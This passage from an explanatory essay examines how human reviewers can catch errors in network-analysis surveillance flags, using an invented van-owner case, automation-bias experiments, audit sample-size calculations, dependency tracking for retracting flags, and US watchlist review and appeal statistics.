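The programming experiment is better evidence that people can improve on a machine, because the hidden errors that participants fixed would otherwise have remained. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown participants how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice may account for some of that gain. Few intelligence analysts receive such feedback, because their agencies rarely learn which flags were wrong.

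Reviewers also need enough time to catch errors. Participants who caught a hidden error had spent several minutes on the task, whereas officers reported spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. Kahn and colleagues think the officers' account is probably incorrect.

A reviewer can also have information that the software lacks. The analyst who dismissed the flag on the takeaway's rider recognised the calls as deliveries, which studying the score further would not have revealed. But such information helps only if the reviewer treats it as a reason to doubt the flag. NSA staff knew that Ahmad Zaidan worked for Al Jazeera but still presented his high score as a success.

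## What must a review include to catch these errors?

A false merge or a wrong seed looks normal on a link chart, so a reviewer has to open the records behind the chart to find one. The procedure below is a proposal, not a description of any agency's practice.

### A flag on a van owner

Suppose the police have a seed, a phone that they believe a smuggler uses. Their software flags anyone two hops away who is connected to the seed through at least three of its contacts. It flags a woman who hires out vans, because five phones have been in touch with both hers and the seed. (The case is invented.) A reviewer would work through her file in this order:

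1. Seed: read the evidence against the seed, count the separate sources behind it, and check that the smuggler still had the phone when the calls took place.
2. Identity: find out who used each phone on the date of each call, and how closely the records matched.
3. Edges: open the original record of each call.
4. Hubs: count the contacts of every phone in between.
5. Independence: ask whether the remaining paths have a common cause.
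6. Removal: delete each edge in turn, and then the seed, to see whether the software would still flag her.

| Check | What the reviewer finds | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Two intelligence reports name the smuggler as the phone's user, but both rely on one informant | 5 |
| Identity | Two of the five phones belong to one mechanic, who changed his number in May | 4 |
| Edges | The seed's only call to a student lasted four seconds and was probably a wrong number | 3 |
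| Hubs | One phone is a taxi firm's switchboard with 6,000 contacts | 2 |
| Independence | The mechanic and his wife both rang about hiring the same van | 1 |

Few real files would fail this many checks. Here, one path is left where the rule requires three, so the flag should go.

The removal test has to come last because deleting any one edge from the original chart leaves four paths, so the flag would survive and look well supported. The test measures the smallest number of edges that must be removed to disconnect two nodes, which Karl Menger proved in 1927 equals the largest number of paths between them that share no edge. That number is five on the original chart and two after the first four checks, and only somebody who knows about the van hire can reduce it to one.

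Deleting the seed always removes a flag of this kind, because every path starts there. The reviewer deletes it to see what other evidence remains. If customs officers had found weapons in one of her vans, the police would still have a case. Without such evidence, the flag is no stronger than one informant's word about somebody else's phone.

When the score is learned, the reviewer can rerun the model without the edge or the seed's label, but this will not reveal mistakes in the model's training labels.

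To check an edge properly, a reviewer needs a second source for it. A call between customers of different phone companies usually leaves a record with each company, and two matching records are much better evidence than one that has only passed NSA's plausibility checks. If both phones are with the same company, the two records may share a mistake.

A doubtful edge can also stay in the graph with a lower weight. *Improving Classification Quality in Uncertain Graphs*, by Dallachiesa, Aggarwal and Palpanas, tests two methods that attach a probability to every edge. One starts with the most reliable edges and adds weaker ones later. On two real data sets, taking reliability into account made the predicted labels more accurate. According to the paper, false edges shorten the distances in a graph, so wrong labels spread faster. However, the methods need someone to estimate the probabilities, and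 the researchers tested software, not people reading charts.

### What should the reviewer see, and when?

A reviewer who sees the score first may look only for reasons to agree with it. Asking for a judgement before showing the score could prevent this, but experiments on this have had mixed results.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it.

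Most of that advantage disappeared when the first group saw the AI's answer and had to confirm or change it. At that step, only 43% gave the right answer, against 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's mistake, while 67 chose "medium". When the AI was right, seeing its answer first helped, with 63% of the people who did so judging both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone.

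The first judgement therefore needs to stay on file after the reviewer has seen the score. An agency could also send every changed answer to a second person who has seen neither the score nor the first reviewer's notes, though these experiments did not test that suggestion.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a different weakness. In one experiment, 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from software that was right 92.5% of the time. They either saw the software's answer from the start, or judged first and saw it only if they had disagreed. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 92.3% and 93.2% respectively. But when the software was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it in about 28% of cases if they saw its answer from the start, and about 38% if they judged first. In two-thirds of the latter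 cases, they had made the same mistake on their own, so no disagreement alerted them.

A rule that sends only disagreements for further review would therefore miss any false merge that both the software and the analyst accept. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, letting participants choose when to see the software's answer did not improve accuracy either. They asked for it in 27% of cases and tended to follow it when they did. All these participants were members of the public, and none had to read a link chart.

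The reviewer should also know how often flags like this one have been right. An overall figure can mislead. Suppose 20 of 100 flags one hop from a seed are correct, but only 18 of 900 flags two hops away are. Precision is then 20% at one hop and 2% at two, but 3.8% overall. The van owner is two hops away, so the relevant figure is 2%.

Prison officials in Catalonia do not see such a figure. They use a program called RisCanvi to rate the risk that inmates will reoffend. According to research that Agudo and colleagues cite, only 18% of the inmates it rated high-risk reoffended, yet officials disagreed with the program 3.2% of the time. The 3.2% figure seems to cover ratings at every level, so it does not show how often officials accepted a mistaken high-risk rating.

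In an earlier face-matching study by Kokje's team, participants followed the software more when told it was highly accurate and less when told it was inaccurate, although its actual accuracy never changed. A wrong accuracy figure would therefore mislead reviewers as easily as a correct one would help them. These experiments did not test precision by hop distance.

The file should also include contrary evidence. In a commentary on an oversight board's report about the American terrorist watchlist, Just Security argued that including "mitigating information" could make officials more careful when they nominate somebody and when they later review the entry. For the van owner, this might be an invoice for the mechanic's hire. Link analysis software would not normally collect an invoice, so a person must be assigned to look for one. Another proposal is a form that requires the reviewer to write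 down the most likely innocent explanation and what would rule it out.

### Audits that measure the system

An agency that only reviews flags one by one does not learn how often its system is wrong, and its overseers may not know either. In a footnote to its 2020 report, PCLOB acknowledges that the error rate in NSA's call records may have been higher or lower than in records collected under other powers. The board did not have time to determine whether that question could be answered.

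To estimate precision, auditors can investigate a random sample of flags. The number they need for a 95% chance of landing within a margin d of the true precision p is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If precision is near 1%, a review needs a sample of 1,521 flags to estimate it within half a percentage point, and only about 15 of those flags would be real targets. If precision were near 50% and a margin of five points were acceptable, 385 flags would be enough.

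Auditors need a larger sample when flags come from the same search, because those flags share a seed and tend to be right or wrong together. If they take ten flags from each search and the correlation between them is 0.1, they need 1.9 times as many as if the flags were independent, or about 2,900. Auditors' own mistakes can also distort the estimate. If they wrongly judge 1% of innocent people to be targets, a system with 1% precision will appear to have about 2%. They therefore need new evidence, such as an interview or a record from another source, because rereading the same file would repeat its errors.

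A review that samples only flagged people cannot find the targets the system missed. Suppose two programs each flag 100 people, 90 of them correctly, but one misses 10 targets and the other misses 900. An audit of their flags would find 90% precision for both.

Finding misses requires a sample of people the system did not flag, and a random sample would have to be very large. In the imaginary country of 50 million, the police program flags 450 of the 500 smugglers and misses 50, so auditors would have to check about a million unflagged people, on average, to find one missed smuggler. They would do better to sample more heavily from people closely linked to known smugglers and people who scored just below the threshold, then adjust their estimates for the uneven sampling.

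Suppose 1,000 unflagged people scored just below the threshold and 40,000 scored well below it. Auditors check 100 of the first group and find three targets, which suggests about 30 in that group. They check 400 of the second group and find none. The second group could still contain targets, because even if it had 300, a sample of 400 would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

Planted test cases measure how often reviewers catch errors. An auditor copies closed files, adds a false merge to some and a wrong seed to others, leaves the rest unaltered, and mixes them into the day's work. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. With only 20 files for each kind of error, the margin would be about 20 points either way. The test covers only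 errors that somebody thought of planting. The fake records must never reach the live database, where another analyst might use one as a seed.

A US bill introduced in August 2025 would require monthly random audits of all the Department of Homeland Security's watchlist nominations, and yearly audits of those that concern Americans, according to LegisTrack's *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (2025). These audits could uncover wrong nominations, but they would not show whom the department had failed to nominate.

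### Retraction

When a reviewer clears somebody, other people's flags may depend on the flag that was removed. For example, the police may have used the van owner's flag, before anyone had reviewed it, to flag a lorry driver she had phoned. To find these dependent flags, the agency must have stored the records and earlier conclusions used to reach each conclusion.

| Conclusion | Rests on |
|---|---|
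| The seed belongs to a smuggler | The informant's reports |
| Flag on the mechanic | The seed, and its calls with the mechanic |
| Flag on the van owner | The flag on the mechanic, and his calls with her |
| Flag on the driver | Either the flag on the van owner and her calls with him, or a customs seizure from his lorry |
| Freeze on the driver's bank account | The flag on the driver |

This table is a dependency graph. If the police clear the van owner, a program can follow the entries downward and reopen the driver's flag and the freeze. The mechanic's flag stays because it does not depend on the van owner's. If the informant admits to lying, the program reopens everything.

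Reopening a flag is different from cancelling it. The driver's flag has a second support, the seizure, which may be enough to justify it. Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen showed in 2007 how a database can keep track of this with ordinary algebra, in which multiplication joins items that are all necessary and addition separates alternatives. For the driver,

flag = (r × a × b × v × c) + z

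where r is the informant's reports, a, b and c are the three sets of calls, v is the van owner's status and z is the seizure. Each is 1 while it stands and 0 once somebody withdraws it. Clearing the van owner sets v to 0 and leaves only z.

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system", a program that recorded the reasons for each of its conclusions so that it could revise a conclusion when a reason no longer held. Since 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium has had a standard called PROV for recording which data, processes and people produced a file. These techniques are well established, but an agency may still not use them.

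A review can miss flags that support only each other. Suppose the software raised the van owner's score because of the driver, and the driver's score because of the van owner. If the mechanic's flag is withdrawn and the program checks only whether each of the other two flags still has some support, it will keep both because they support each other. The program must first suspend every dependent flag, then restore only those it can rebuild from the original records.

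For a graph neural network, a complete list of dependencies would include every label in the training data, so it would not be useful. To measure the effect of a wrong label, the agency would have to retrain the model without it and compare the scores.

A record can be impossible to remove if it doesn't explain why it was added. The American Civil Liberties Union's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* describes an official review that found more than 50,000 watchlist records that nobody could remove for this reason. One person had stayed on the list for almost five years after the case was resolved.

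The agency also has to record that it cleared someone, or the next data update will flag them again. American border and airport agencies do this for travellers they mistake for people on the watchlist. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), border officials create an "override record" so that the system does not send the traveller for extra checks again, and the airport security agency keeps a "Cleared List".

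The 2025 bill would add deadlines, according to PRIA, a service that summarises legislation. The department would have 24 hours to tell the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center about an error. If nobody fixed it within 30 days, the department would have to take it to the head of one of those agencies. A quick correction at the source would help, but it would not by itself undo decisions that relied on the entry.

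### How many flags can people review?

The police program that scans the whole country flags about 50,000 people. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes more than 8,300 hours, or over five years for one analyst who reviews for 1,600 hours a year. Ten minutes is too little for the checks on the van owner's file, which involve requests to phone companies. At four hours each, reviewing everyone flagged would take 125 analysts a year.

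An agency without those people will probably spend less time on each flag. With 2,000 hours a year for 50,000 flags, reviewers have 2.4 minutes per flag, which is enough to notice a hub on the chart but not to find out who used a phone last May.

The agency therefore has to limit searches before running them. If it has 2,000 hours a year for reviews and a proper review takes four, it can handle 500 flags a year, and should approve only as many searches as will produce that number. A two-hop search from a real smuggler produces about nine flags if it covers 1,600 people, so the agency could review the results of 55 such searches. If hubs expand the search to 81,000 people, it produces about 88 flags, and the agency could review only five searches a year.

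Raising the threshold also reduces the number of flags, but it misses targets who make few calls. Reviewing only the highest scores has a similar drawback, and it leaves many flags unexamined. Unexamined flags should expire, because an official who finds one years later may mistake it for a confirmed suspicion. No flagged person should become a new seed until somebody has finished the review, so that a cascade grows no faster than people can check it.

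Audits use the same staff hours as the agency's reviews, and a system with 1% precision takes many hours to audit as well as to run. At four hours a case, auditing the sample of 1,521 flags takes about 6,100 hours, three times the agency's whole budget for reviews.

### Before the search, before action or on appeal

Checking a seed before the search prevents the most harm, because no contact's records are retrieved until someone has examined the seed. The software must also follow this rule. The NSA required approval for every seed, but only 11% of the numbers on its alert list had met the standard for approval.

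Requiring the same approval at each hop would stop more errors but also some good searches. Bamzai and Nitze pointed out in PCLOB's 2020 report that investigators who know nothing about a go-between may be unable to show the "reasonable articulable suspicion" needed to search that person's records. This is a strong objection to repeating the full legal test, but a much weaker one to a quick check of whether the go-between's number is correct, who uses it and whether it is a hub, since none of this requires suspicion of the user.

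Review before action is the main safeguard for the American watchlist. Agencies nominate people, and the FBI-run Threat Screening Center accepts or rejects each nomination. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. But GAO describes a category called "watchlist exceptions" for people who have a connection to known or suspected terrorists without meeting that standard. An American citizen in this category may lose access to faster airport screening. A reviewer who applies the rules correctly will approve these listings because of the person's connections.

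When action cannot wait for a review, as with banks putting a hold on stolen money, the review has to follow quickly. India's proposed time limits were meant to ensure that.

Appeals are the last check, and they come after the harm is done. Americans who have trouble traveling can complain to the Department of Homeland Security, and GAO counted about 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it.

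| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it; mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive list | 9 | 3% |

Officials removed a third of the listed people who complained, not counting the 21 mistaken identities. That is a high rate for entries that had already passed a review, but it is not an error rate for the watchlist. Some of the 88 may have belonged on the list at first and later cut their ties with a suspect, and people who complain are probably more likely than others to have a good case.

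People who appeal receive little information. Americans on the no-fly list can ask for confirmation that they are on it and, where possible, the reasons. Nine did so in the same period. Officials moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when it ended. The complaints system also deals only with travel. Someone whom the police investigate because of a phone call two hops from a suspect would have no reason to use it unless they also had trouble at an airport.
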